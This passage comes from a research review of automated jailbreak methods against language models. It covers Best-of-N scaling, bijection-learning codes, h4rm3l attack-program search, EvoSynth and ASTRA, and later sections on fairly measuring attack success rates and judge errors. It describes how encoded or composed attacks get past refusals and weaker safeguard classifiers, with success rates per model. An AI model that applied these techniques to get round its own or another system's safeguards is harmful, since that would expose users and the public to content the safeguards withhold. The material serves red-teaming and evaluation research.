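where a and b are constants for each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000. Those two points give b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in N roughly halves −log(ASR). The curve passes through 62% at N = 1,000 and would reach 88% at N = 100,000. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000 for text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate what a richer attacker might achieve.

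This pattern is surprising at first, because the chance that N independent attempts at a single request all fail drops exponentially with N. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds 99.5% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slower rise in overall ASR by differences in difficulty among requests. Some requests have a tiny chance of success per attempt, and these determine how the ASR rises once the easier ones have succeeded. With a 0.01% chance per attempt, 10,000 attempts all fail 37% of the time. If the distribution of per-attempt success chances follows a power law near zero, the average failure rate across requests also falls as a power law.

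*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. On five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent drifted as N grew. Biroli explains the drift with a model that has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the failure rate falls faster and faster. A curve fitted to few attempts would then underestimate the danger of many. Hughes and colleagues saw such underestimates on the models that ended with the highest ASRs. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do, but a check with altered letters gave a similar result. The power law is still a good approximation over the tenfold range that Hughes and colleagues tested.

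### Encodings

Encoding a request hides it more thoroughly than random alterations, which leave it readable, but the target model must decode it to answer. Older attacks used codes that models had learned from their training data, such as Base64, Morse code and simple ciphers. There are only a few such codes, and a weak model may not have learned them.

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2025) teach the model a new code inside the prompt. The code is a bijection, a reversible mapping from each letter to its own replacement. Their program invents a random mapping, explains it, gives ten example translations and adds the encoded request. The model replies in the same code, and the program translates the reply. If an attempt fails, the program invents another code.

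The difficulty of a code is adjustable. Huang and colleagues define a code's dispersion as the number of letters it changes. A code that swaps "a" with "e" and "n" with "r" has a dispersion of 4 and turns "France" into "Fnerca". A dispersion of 26 changes every letter of the alphabet. Replacing letters with two-digit numbers makes a code harder still.

The next table gives success rates on 320 requests. Bijection learning had 20 attempts per request on the Claude models and 36 or 40 on the GPT models. In the comparison column, a request counts as successful if any of 11 older encodings worked.

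| Target model (2024) | Bijection learning | Any of 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% |

The lead comes partly from the larger number of attempts, since repeated sampling more than doubled the success rate of a single code on every model.

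Codes of medium difficulty worked best. The model recognised and refused requests if the code was too easy, and produced gibberish or an empty pleasantry if it was too hard. More capable models could follow harder codes, and in a test of 35 requests, the attack's peak success rate was generally highest against the most capable model in a family. Huang and colleagues conclude that bijection attacks grow stronger as models improve. They suggest that translating uses up processing that the model would otherwise apply to recognising harmful requests.

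The rates in the table fit this conclusion less well. The attack succeeded more often on Claude 3 Haiku than on the more capable Claude 3 Opus, and more often on GPT-4o-mini than on GPT-4o. Differences in safety training may sometimes outweigh the effect of capability. The finding that an attacker can match the code to the target is better supported. If a safeguard classifier is weaker than the main model, an attacker can choose a code that only the main model understands. Huang and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations, and it stopped nearly all the attacks only by also blocking 96% of harmless encoded requests.

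### h4rm3l: attacks as programs

Letter scrambling, encodings and story templates all turn one piece of text into another, so an attacker can apply several in a row. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for such combinations. Its building blocks, called primitives, can translate a text, encode it, rewrite it persuasively or put it inside a role-play scenario. Some primitives call another language model to do the rewriting. An attack is a program that applies primitives in order, and an attacker can use the same program on any request.

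The order of the primitives matters. For the toy model, a program could put the question about France into capital letters and then encode it in Base64. Encoding it first and then capitalizing the result would garble the question, because Base64 treats upper-case and lower-case letters as different symbols.

Two of the primitives are generic. One adds any chosen text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python function. Together they can express every attack that the full set of primitives can, but a programmer who uses only these two must write out in full what a specialised primitive does in one step.

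Since an attack is a program, finding a good one becomes a problem of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a stated goal. Here the goal is a high ASR on a particular target model. The search begins with a pool of 22 published attacks rewritten in the language. One iteration has five steps:

1. The search selects 15 example programs from the pool.
2. It shows them to an auxiliary language model, along with the available primitives, and asks for 20 new programs.
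3. It discards any program that isn't valid.
4. It applies each remaining program to five prohibited requests, sends the results to the target and has GPT-4 judge the replies. The program's score is the share of the five that succeeded.
5. It adds the programs that scored above the pool's average to the pool.

An iteration therefore sends at most 100 queries to the target. The auxiliary model's weights don't change, so the search improves only because the examples in the prompt get better.

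### Choosing the next examples

If the search always chose the 15 highest-scoring programs, it would produce variations on a few early successes. If it chose at random, it would waste attempts on weak examples. Doumbouya and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each program in the pool, the search draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it as the program's chance of selection. The draw comes from the distribution

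Beta(λts, λt(1 − s))

where s is the program's score, t is the number of the iteration and λ is a constant that sets how quickly the search settles down. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe an uncertain probability. This one always has a mean of s, and its standard deviation is

√( s(1 − s) ÷ (λt + 1) )

For a program that scored 0.8, the standard deviation of the draw is √(0.16 ÷ 2) = 0.28 when λt = 1 and √(0.16 ÷ 11) = 0.12 when λt = 10. Early draws vary widely, so low-scoring programs have a real chance of being selected. A program that scored 0.2 draws a higher number than one that scored 0.8 about 8% of the time at λt = 1, but only about 0.2% of the time at λt = 10. The search therefore shifts gradually from trying many programs to favoring those with high scores.

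Doumbouya and colleagues also tried judging an example by its offspring, the new programs that the auxiliary model wrote after seeing it. This rule draws from Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S is the sum of the offspring's scores and F is the sum of their shortfalls from 1. A program that rarely works but leads to good ones would still do well. On GPT-4o, both rules beat random selection, and the rule based on a program's own score was the most efficient. By the tenth iteration, the best 20 programs found with that rule averaged more than 80%.

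### The cost of scoring on five requests

The researchers tested each program on only five requests to make the search faster, which makes the scores unreliable. Suppose an attack truly works on 40% of requests. The probability that it succeeds on at least four out of five is

5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.087

so it would score 80% or more about 9% of the time. If all 20 programs in an iteration had a true rate of 40%, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them scored that high.

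The search never retests a program in its pool, so a program that scores well by luck keeps that score. The selection rule makes this problem worse because its distribution narrows as iterations pass, even without new evidence about that program. The offspring rule avoids this flaw because its distribution narrows only as more offspring receive scores.

The judge also introduces errors. It agreed with the human consensus on 78% of a sample of replies, and 28% of the replies it labeled harmful were not harmful.

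Results from the search are therefore likely to be too high. On Llama 3 8B, the best 20 programs averaged more than 80% during the search. When the researchers tested the ten highest-scoring programs on 50 requests, the best result for that model was 74%.

### What h4rm3l found

The searches produced 15,891 new attacks on six models from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 2,656 had an estimated ASR of at least 40%, meaning at least two successes in five requests. An attack with a true rate of 20% would reach that threshold 26% of the time, so probably fewer than 2,656 attacks are really this effective.

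The 50-request benchmark gives better estimates. It compared the 22 published attacks with 60 of the new ones, ten for each target.

| Target model | Highest ASR | Lead over the best published attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 50 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 32 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 10 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 42 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 46 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% | 42 points |

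The two Claude results aren't comparable with the others. Anthropic noticed the harmful content during the search and applied extra safety filters to the researchers' account before the benchmark. The lower rates therefore reflect those filters as well as the models' training.

Attacks with more primitives generally had higher success rates. Doumbouya and colleagues see this as evidence that combining jailbreaks makes them stronger. The search may also have contributed to this, since it builds new programs from successful ones and may lengthen them.

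Most attacks worked much better on the model they were made for than on others, but attacks made for any of the six targets transferred well to the GPT models. Attacks also transferred to some extent between the two Anthropic models and between the two OpenAI models, but the best attacks on Llama 3 70B failed on Llama 3 8B. Small changes to a program could also greatly change its success rate.

The specialised primitives mattered. When the researchers allowed only the two generic ones, the best 20 attacks on GPT-4o still averaged below 70% after 80 iterations. Programs built from the generic primitives could in principle do everything the others could, so the auxiliary model evidently had trouble writing the steps itself. The specialised primitives' names may also have given it useful hints. *Claudini* similarly found that, for gradient attacks, agents did much worse without a library of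 published methods. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, which evolves combinations of phrases and token blocks against Llama 3 8B, also found that the choice of building blocks was especially important.

### Agents that rewrite their own attacks

Chen and colleagues' EvoSynth does not use a supplied set of primitives. One agent proposes an idea for an attack, and a second writes a program to carry it out. If the program fails, the second agent uses the target's reply and the judge's verdict to rewrite it. A third agent runs the finished program and continues the conversation with the target. A coordinator decides whether a failure calls for new code or a new idea. In h4rm3l, by contrast, the auxiliary model receives only earlier programs, not the target's replies.

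EvoSynth could use up to 180 queries per request. It succeeded on 85.5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method, and averaged 95.9% across seven models. Replacing the agent that writes the programs with a simpler alternative lowered the average to 68.1%, the largest drop for any of the four agents.

Chen and colleagues report that a fifth of the programs were general enough to use on more than 80% of requests. This figure is based on how often the system chose each program, which is weaker evidence of generality than testing every program on every request. They also examined whether more complicated programs succeeded more often. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of calls a program made to other language models had a correlation of 0.20 with success, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

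ASTRA evolves written advice instead of programs. After each attempt, a language model describes the strategy used and files it as effective, promising or ineffective, according to the judge's score. For a new request, the system retrieves three strategies from each category, choosing those whose original requests were most similar. AutoDAN-Turbo also keeps a library, but ASTRA adds explicit warnings about what failed and why. With at most ten queries per request, ASTRA's success rate averaged 80.6% over eight models, but was only 36.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Successful attacks took 2.4 queries on average.

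*Evolving Jailbreaks* applies the same approach to encodings. Its system, EvoJail, evolves pairs of programs, one to encode a request and one to decode it. Random edits would usually break such a pair, so a language model makes the edits and tries to repair any pair that doesn't return the original text.

### Old methods on new models

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had a coding agent revise them. It tested the original and revised versions with 50 requests on four recent models: Qwen3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. StochasticMonkeys in the table is a random-perturbation method similar to Best-of-N.

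| Method | Original, average | Revised, average | Revised, GPT-5.6 Luna only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 2.0% | 35.5% | 6% |
| StochasticMonkeys | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| CipherChat | 13.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Bijection learning | 3.5% | 15.0% | 0% |
| h4rm3l | 23.5% | 75.5% | 8% |

The original methods hardly work any more, except on DeepSeek-V4 Flash, where h4rm3l reached 88%. Bijection learning did not become more effective as models improved, at least with fixed settings. An attacker who adjusted the code to each model might do better. These tests also don't show what 10,000 random perturbations would achieve.

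Revising a single method helped much less on GPT-5.6 Luna than on the other models, but combining methods worked on Luna too. Ma and colleagues used h4rm3l's offspring rule to choose which methods to combine. One combined program had an average success rate of only 36.5%, compared with 60.5% for the stronger of the two methods it came from. Combining that program with h4rm3l produced an attack that succeeded on every request for all four models.

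The agent developed its attacks on these same models and requests, so Ma and colleagues also tested some of the best ones on new requests and three other models. The evolved attacks had an average success rate of 64.6% on the new models, compared with 37.5% for the best of the original methods. Individual attacks were less dependable, and one that had averaged 96.5% during development succeeded on only 12% of requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

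## How can jailbreak methods be compared fairly?

Two published attack success rates (ASRs) may differ because one jailbreak method works better or because the researchers measured them differently. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, contrast the reported ASRs of QueryAttack (82.2%), which disguises a request as a structured query, and Past-Tense (88.0%), which rewords it as a question about the past. The first figure is for GPT-4 and the second is for GPT-4o, on different sets of requests, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

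### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The ASRs must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). A drug trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

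To define the quantity, they use a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion s, which is the verdict a perfect judge would give on each reply
- a distribution 𝒟 over the requests an attacker might make
- the conditions 𝒞, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the target model's settings.

The attack success probability, α, is the chance that an attack on a random request from 𝒟 meets criterion s under conditions 𝒞. For the toy model that refuses to name capital cities, s might require the reply to name the correct capital, 𝒟 might give every country equal weight, and 𝒞 might allow one reply per question. The ASR estimates α, because a tester has only a sample of requests and an imperfect judge.

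### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a method has a 5% chance of success per attempt on every request. With one attempt per request, its expected ASR is 5%. If the tester makes 50 independent attempts and counts the request as broken after any success, the expected ASR is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 0.92

The method is the same in both cases, but α has changed because the conditions allow more attempts. The increase also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If one request in twenty always succeeded and the rest never did, the average success rate would still be 5% per attempt, but 50 attempts would not raise the ASR.

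A 2023 paper made an uneven comparison of this kind when it introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. The paper reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for the gradient search GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that GCG had one reply per request, using the suffix from the last of 500 steps. Generation Exploitation had 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. A fairer comparison would have tested 392 of GCG's 500 suffixes.

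Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether changing the sampling settings made Llama 2 easier to jailbreak. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and a small chance per reply becomes much larger over 49 replies.

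Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak method. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 unaltered requests from Chu and colleagues' *JailbreakRadar*. With 50 replies per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. *JailbreakRadar* reported an ASR of 88% on the same model for LAA, the best of its 17 methods, with about 50 attempts. Most of the other methods were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't reliable. But a new method that takes the best of many attempts should at least beat repeated sampling of the plain request. Best-of-N, which also alters the text at random each time, would be a harder baseline to beat.

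### Choosing the requests

A test should use requests that a model ought to refuse, but many of the 160 in *JailbreakRadar* did not meet this standard. Without any jailbreak, Llama 2 7B answered 31% of them and Vicuna 7B answered 52%, and in some categories the rates reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found innocuous ones, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. *JailbreakRadar* had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is poor evidence that the models were unsafe. The same problem affects the 83% for repeated sampling, since some of those requests needed no jailbreak.

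### What the benchmarks standardised

Benchmarks fix some of these choices for every tester. AdvBench, released with GCG in 2023, gave researchers a common set of harmful requests. HarmBench, from 2024, specified the threat model and scoring more clearly. Its judge is a trained classifier that takes the reply and a description of the harmful behaviour as input. According to Hong and colleagues' table of earlier benchmarks, HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 32 models with shared settings. These included the maximum reply length, which matters because the HarmBench researchers found that measured ASRs fell as replies grew longer.

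JailbreakBench, also from 2024, focuses on repeatability. It fixes the software settings and publishes runnable attacks and a leaderboard, so other researchers can rerun an attack later and track progress. Its first tests were smaller, covering four attacks, five defences and four models, but they compared six judges.

StrongREJECT standardised how to grade a model's reply to a jailbreak attempt. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) describes StrongREJECT's three criteria as whether the model clearly refuses, how specific the reply is and how credible it is. A vague or implausible reply therefore scores lower than a specific, credible one, even when the model doesn't refuse.

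These benchmarks don't specify how much effort each attack may use. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing benchmarks for also ignoring large differences in how natural the attacks' text is.

### How judge errors distort the comparison

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. With one reply per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

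expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models have the same α of 0.5 and the judge correctly classifies 80% of replies from each, yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. Those results imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The second model looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to count its replies as successful jailbreaks, whether or not they are.

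If a tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned around to recover the true value:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The tester has to measure those rates separately for each target model and each method, usually by having people grade a sample of replies, but few studies do this. The rates can differ between models. For example, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's style of refusal for compliance, but this rarely happened with other models. The rates can also differ between methods, since an unreadable suffix may confuse the target into producing text that looks like an answer but isn't one.

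False positives inflate the attack success rate (ASR) much more when a method gets repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed replies as successes and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of marking at least one of 50 failed replies as a success. A method that never works could then have a measured ASR of 64% if it gets 50 attempts at each request.

Xu and colleagues compared seven automated judges with human graders. A system in which several language models discuss each reply gave an attack success rate (ASR) within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. A single model that answered yes or no was off by 11.66 points, and LlamaGuard was off by 8.33. A small gap in ASR doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because missed successes and false positives can cancel out. The multi-model judge also had an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines the share of flagged replies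 that are real successes with the share of real successes that the judge flags, so the two kinds of error don't cancel. LlamaGuard had an F1 of 0.90 and used about one-eighteenth as many tokens.

A judge's accuracy may differ from one study to the next. The table below gives F1 scores that Jiang and colleagues measured on three sets of labelled replies.

| Judge | JailbreakBench | JailJudge | Safe-RLHF |
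|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Beaver | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

Beaver's developers trained it on Safe-RLHF data, which explains its high score there. Jiang and colleagues also found that several judges, including LlamaGuard 3, missed replies that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful information.

The judge's input can matter as much as the choice of judge. Hong and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to grade saved replies to ABJAttack, which hides a request inside a role description. The classifier counted 3% to 18% of the replies as harmful when it received the original request as the behaviour to look for, and 83% to 94% of the same replies when it received the full jailbreak prompt instead. The classifier may have reacted to harmful wording in the jailbreak prompt, or missed replies that answered the request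 in its disguised form.

Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using a judge that sees only the reply. It gave ASRs between the two extremes, from 27% to 61%. But such a judge can't check whether the reply answers the question. No human graded the replies, so it is unknown which setting gave the most accurate ASRs.

### Compliance without a useful answer

A jailbroken model can also try to answer a question but get it wrong. Judges often can't detect this, because checking a harmful answer takes expertise and may be unsafe. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and graded their answers.

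The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak fails to recover:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) uses the same measure and counts only the questions on which the jailbreak succeeded. If the toy model would normally name 90% of capitals correctly but names only 60% correctly when a jailbreak gets it to answer, the tax is 33%.

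When a system prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics problems, the translation attack MultiJail and the tree search TAP each cut its accuracy on the hardest problems by more than 40%. PAIR, which has an attacker model rewrite the request after each failure, cut it by more than 80%. Harder problems didn't consistently lead to larger percentage losses, and both PAIR and TAP had their largest losses on primary-school word problems. Rewriting may partly explain these losses, since a rewritten problem can omit a number or a condition, and PAIR lacks TAP's check for off-topic prompts.

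The tax can reverse a ranking of methods. If a model normally answers every question correctly, a method with an ASR of 90% and a tax of 80% produces correct answers to 18% of questions, while one with an ASR of 60% and no tax produces correct answers to 60%. Small errors matter more in mathematics than in many harmful requests, such as a request for an insulting paragraph, so the size of the tax may not carry over to other subjects.

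### A test under matched conditions

Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 target models, using the same 100 requests throughout. They chose 50 requests that models often answered without a jailbreak and 50 that models usually refused. Six of the target models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were black-box, and the other five were small open models, which were white-box. Three automated judges graded each of the 166,200 replies.

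Because they had each model's reply to the plain request, they could see how an attack changed the reply. The next table gives averages over the 16 attacks that work with black-box access, with no defence in place, as shares of all requests.

| | Black-box models | White-box models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply to the plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Attack turned a safe reply harmful | 20.4% | 21.2% |
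| Attack turned a harmful reply safe | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful reply under attack (ASR) | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The ASR is the rate of harmful replies to plain requests, plus the newly harmful replies under attack, minus the harmful replies the attacks disrupted. For the black-box models, 10.3 + 20.4 − 4.2 = 26.5%. On the white-box models, the attacks disrupted almost as many harmful replies as they created. Ministral-8B gave harmful replies to 55.2% of the plain requests but to an average of only 24.8% under attack. It often couldn't interpret reversed or encoded requests. Comparing only ASRs would make Ministral look safer than GPT-4.1, which had an ASR of 38.9% but gave harmful replies to only 12% of the plain requests.

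The white-box models resisted the attacks less well than the black-box ones, although the rates of newly harmful replies were similar, at 20.4% and 21.2%. The white-box models refused fewer plain requests, so the attacks had fewer safe replies to turn harmful. Of the replies that were safe to begin with, the attacks turned about 23% harmful on the black-box models and 33% on the white-box ones. The gap in disruption also shrinks when measured as a share of the replies that were harmful to begin with, of which the attacks disrupted about 41% on the black-box models and 56% on the white-box ones.

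Leaving out a single method could change which kind of attack led. On the black-box models, attacks that encode or transform the request appeared to lead by 2.3 percentage points, but they trailed by 1.7 points when the researchers left out CodeChameleon. On the white-box models, attacks that search with the help of a language model led by 3.9 points, but they trailed by 2.0 points without GPTFuzzer.

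Even a single method can have several success rates. ABJAttack uses an assistant model to write the role description. Against Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 27% of requests when Qwen3-8B was also the assistant and on 61% when the assistant was Vicuna-13B, an older model that never refused to help. The requests it succeeded on also varied with the assistant, and it succeeded on 88% of requests with at least one of the four assistants tested. A paper that reported 88% as the method's ASR would again be counting several attempts at each request.

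Measurements of defences have similar problems. An output filter that searches for forbidden phrases cut the ASR on black-box models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, raised the ASR by 3.2 points when scored by the main judge, lowered it by 2.0 points when scored by a refusal-phrase rule, and had no clear effect when scored by HarmBench's classifier.

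### Cost, reliability and reach

An attacker may care about more than the ASR. Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and also measured cost, consistency and transfer. The table shows five of the attacks. ReNeLLM hides a request in a harmless-looking task, ActorBreaker works over several turns, and CodeAttacker puts the request into code. LAA wraps the request in a hand-written template and searches at random for a suffix. (Xu and colleagues call it LLM-Adaptive.)

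| Attack | Average ASR | Tokens used | Variation between attempts | ASR after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 5,682 | 0.44 | 32.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 81,789 | 0.15 | 30.6% |
| LAA | 57.7% | 444,005 | 0.03 | 43.4% |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 889 | 0.06 | 18.0% |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 74,162 | 0.31 | 28.4% |

No attack is best on every measure. ReNeLLM has the highest average ASR but is the least consistent, and LAA transfers best but uses about 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttacker. The averages also hide large differences between models. LAA's ASR was 99% on DeepSeek-V3 but 0% on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. ReNeLLM's ASR was also 0% on Qwen2.5-Max, but 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

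Xu and colleagues measure how much an attack's success depends on a few models. They divide its ASR on each model by the sum of its ASRs on all of them, square the results and add them up. An attack that works equally well on ten models scores 0.10, and one that works on only one model scores 1. CodeAttacker and ActorBreaker both scored 0.11, and LAA scored 0.16.

The variation in the table measures only how consistent an attack's results are. It is the standard deviation of successes and failures over ten attempts at the same question, averaged over 12 questions, so an attack that always fails scores zero, just like one that always succeeds. DrAttack and AutoDAN-Turbo both scored 0.12, though DrAttack's average ASR was 25.6% and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 40.2%.

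The researchers also divide an attack's ASR after transfer by its ASR on the original model. DrAttack has the highest ratio, at 2.62, because it rarely worked on the original models. It succeeded only 11.4% of the time after transfer.

### Reproducing published attacks

Comparing many methods on the same models takes a lot of programming, since each method has its own code and settings. Jailbreak Foundry automates this work. One AI agent reads a paper and plans the implementation, another writes the code, and a third checks it against the plan. Fang and colleagues used it to reproduce 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the original code. Each reproduction took 28 minutes on average.

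They then ran each attack under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper. The reproduced ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average is small mainly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high. The procedure also favoured high results, because a second agent tried to repair an attack that fell more than 10 points short but not one that scored too high. The reproduction with the 20-point gain used stronger retries than the original, so it wasn't quite the same method.

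Papers often leave out details that affect the result. For five of the attacks, the researchers compared reproductions made with and without access to the original code. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. For GTA, a multi-turn attack, access to the code raised the ASR by 48.6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks in one system against ten models, using the AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o judge. The ASR on GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5% but ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94% for a version of JAIL-CON. On GPT-OSS-120B, the average was only 9.1%, but Mousetrap, which gives the model steps for decoding a disguised request, reached 82%. Every attack had an ASR of at least 50% on GPT-3.5.

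One method, JAIL-CON, made the best kind of attack appear to depend on the model, much as a single method affected the comparison of categories in the tests by Hong and colleagues. On GPT-4, attacks that revise the prompt using the target's replies averaged 71.5%, against 45.0% for attacks that sample many prompts independently. On GPT-5.1, the revising attacks averaged 26.8% and the sampling attacks 50.9%. Two of the five sampling attacks are versions of JAIL-CON, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 23.5%, slightly below the revising attacks.

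### Equal budgets and equally natural text

Each attack in Jailbreak Foundry ran with its own default settings, so some could make many more attempts than others. Giving every attack the same number of attempts can change their ranking. Suppose one method succeeds on 30% of requests at the first attempt and never improves, while another has an independent 5% chance per attempt on every request. The second method has a lower ASR than the first if both get six attempts or fewer, and a higher ASR if they get seven or more.

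There is no neutral unit for the budget. Queries matter most to someone attacking a commercial model, who pays for each one and may lose the account. An attacker with the weights of an open model has no such limit and is limited mainly by computation. GCG may run a local model 256,000 times to find one suffix and then send it to a commercial model in a single query. *Claudini*, which compares gradient searches, therefore fixes the number of arithmetic operations. This works well for methods that all run on the target's weights, but it's less informative about PAIR, where most of the effort may go into the attacker model. A graph of ASR against queries and another against computation would let readers choose the budget that fits their case.

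Boreiko and colleagues reported the total computation and required all attacks to meet the same standard of natural text. To measure this, they counted how often each bigram, or pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and other text. They used the counts to estimate the probability of each token given the one before it. The perplexity of a passage is the geometric mean of the inverses of these probabilities. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the inverses are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the perplexity is 100.

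A filter rejected any prompt containing eight consecutive tokens whose perplexity reached 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. The researchers calculated perplexity from bigram counts rather than a language model's probabilities because the counts take little compute to look up and don't depend on the target model. The counts also let them see exactly which word pairs made a prompt suspicious.

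The filter blocks most prompts produced by the original versions of GCG and LAA. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted five attacks to it, for instance by limiting GCG to token swaps that pass. The table shows average ASRs on ten open models, each given a system prompt to behave safely. BEAST is another token search, designed to keep its text fluent.

| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
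|---|---|---|
| LAA | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

With adaptation, LAA lost only seven points and still did far better than the attacks designed to write fluent text. Someone who tested only the original attacks would have wrongly concluded that the filter stops LAA. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searches over tokens outperform attacks that use a language model. LAA's lead is weak evidence for this, because LAA also starts from a hand-written template. GCG, which has no template, led PAIR by only 11 points.

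Using another filter might also have changed which method ranked first. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, Prompt-Guard stopped LAA completely but did little against PAIR. LAA's developers hadn't adapted it to Prompt-Guard, so that result may underestimate LAA in the same way.

### What a comparison should report

A published ASR is hard to interpret without the target model's version and settings, the set of requests and the success rate of the plain requests. The paper should also state how many replies each request received, how the researchers combined them into one verdict, and how many queries and how much computation the attack used. It should name any assistant model the attack uses. Readers also need the judge's exact input and its error rates against human graders, reported separately for each target and method. Hong and colleagues recommend publishing the replies, including those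 from failed attempts, so that other researchers can regrade them.

With that information, a reader can judge whether one method beats another on a particular model within a particular budget, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking. GPTFuzzer was the strongest of the 16 black-box attacks on all five white-box models that Hong and colleagues tested, and also on GPT-5.2. In *RedDarwin*, the original version of GPTFuzzer averaged only 2% on four other recent models. A developer who tests only with the top attack from the latest comparison could easily miss a serious weakness, as the results for GPT-OSS-120B show. Fang and colleagues recommend using a small but varied set of attacks instead.

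## How well do current models resist automated jailbreaks?

Resistance to automated jailbreaks differs widely between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, a program that combined known tricks at random found 63 reusable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts still find jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested, and the institute's testers have since found more.

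Several models are newer than these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared in November, and Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also recent. Results for their predecessors may not apply to them, because a new version can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces.

### Refusals, classifiers and accounts

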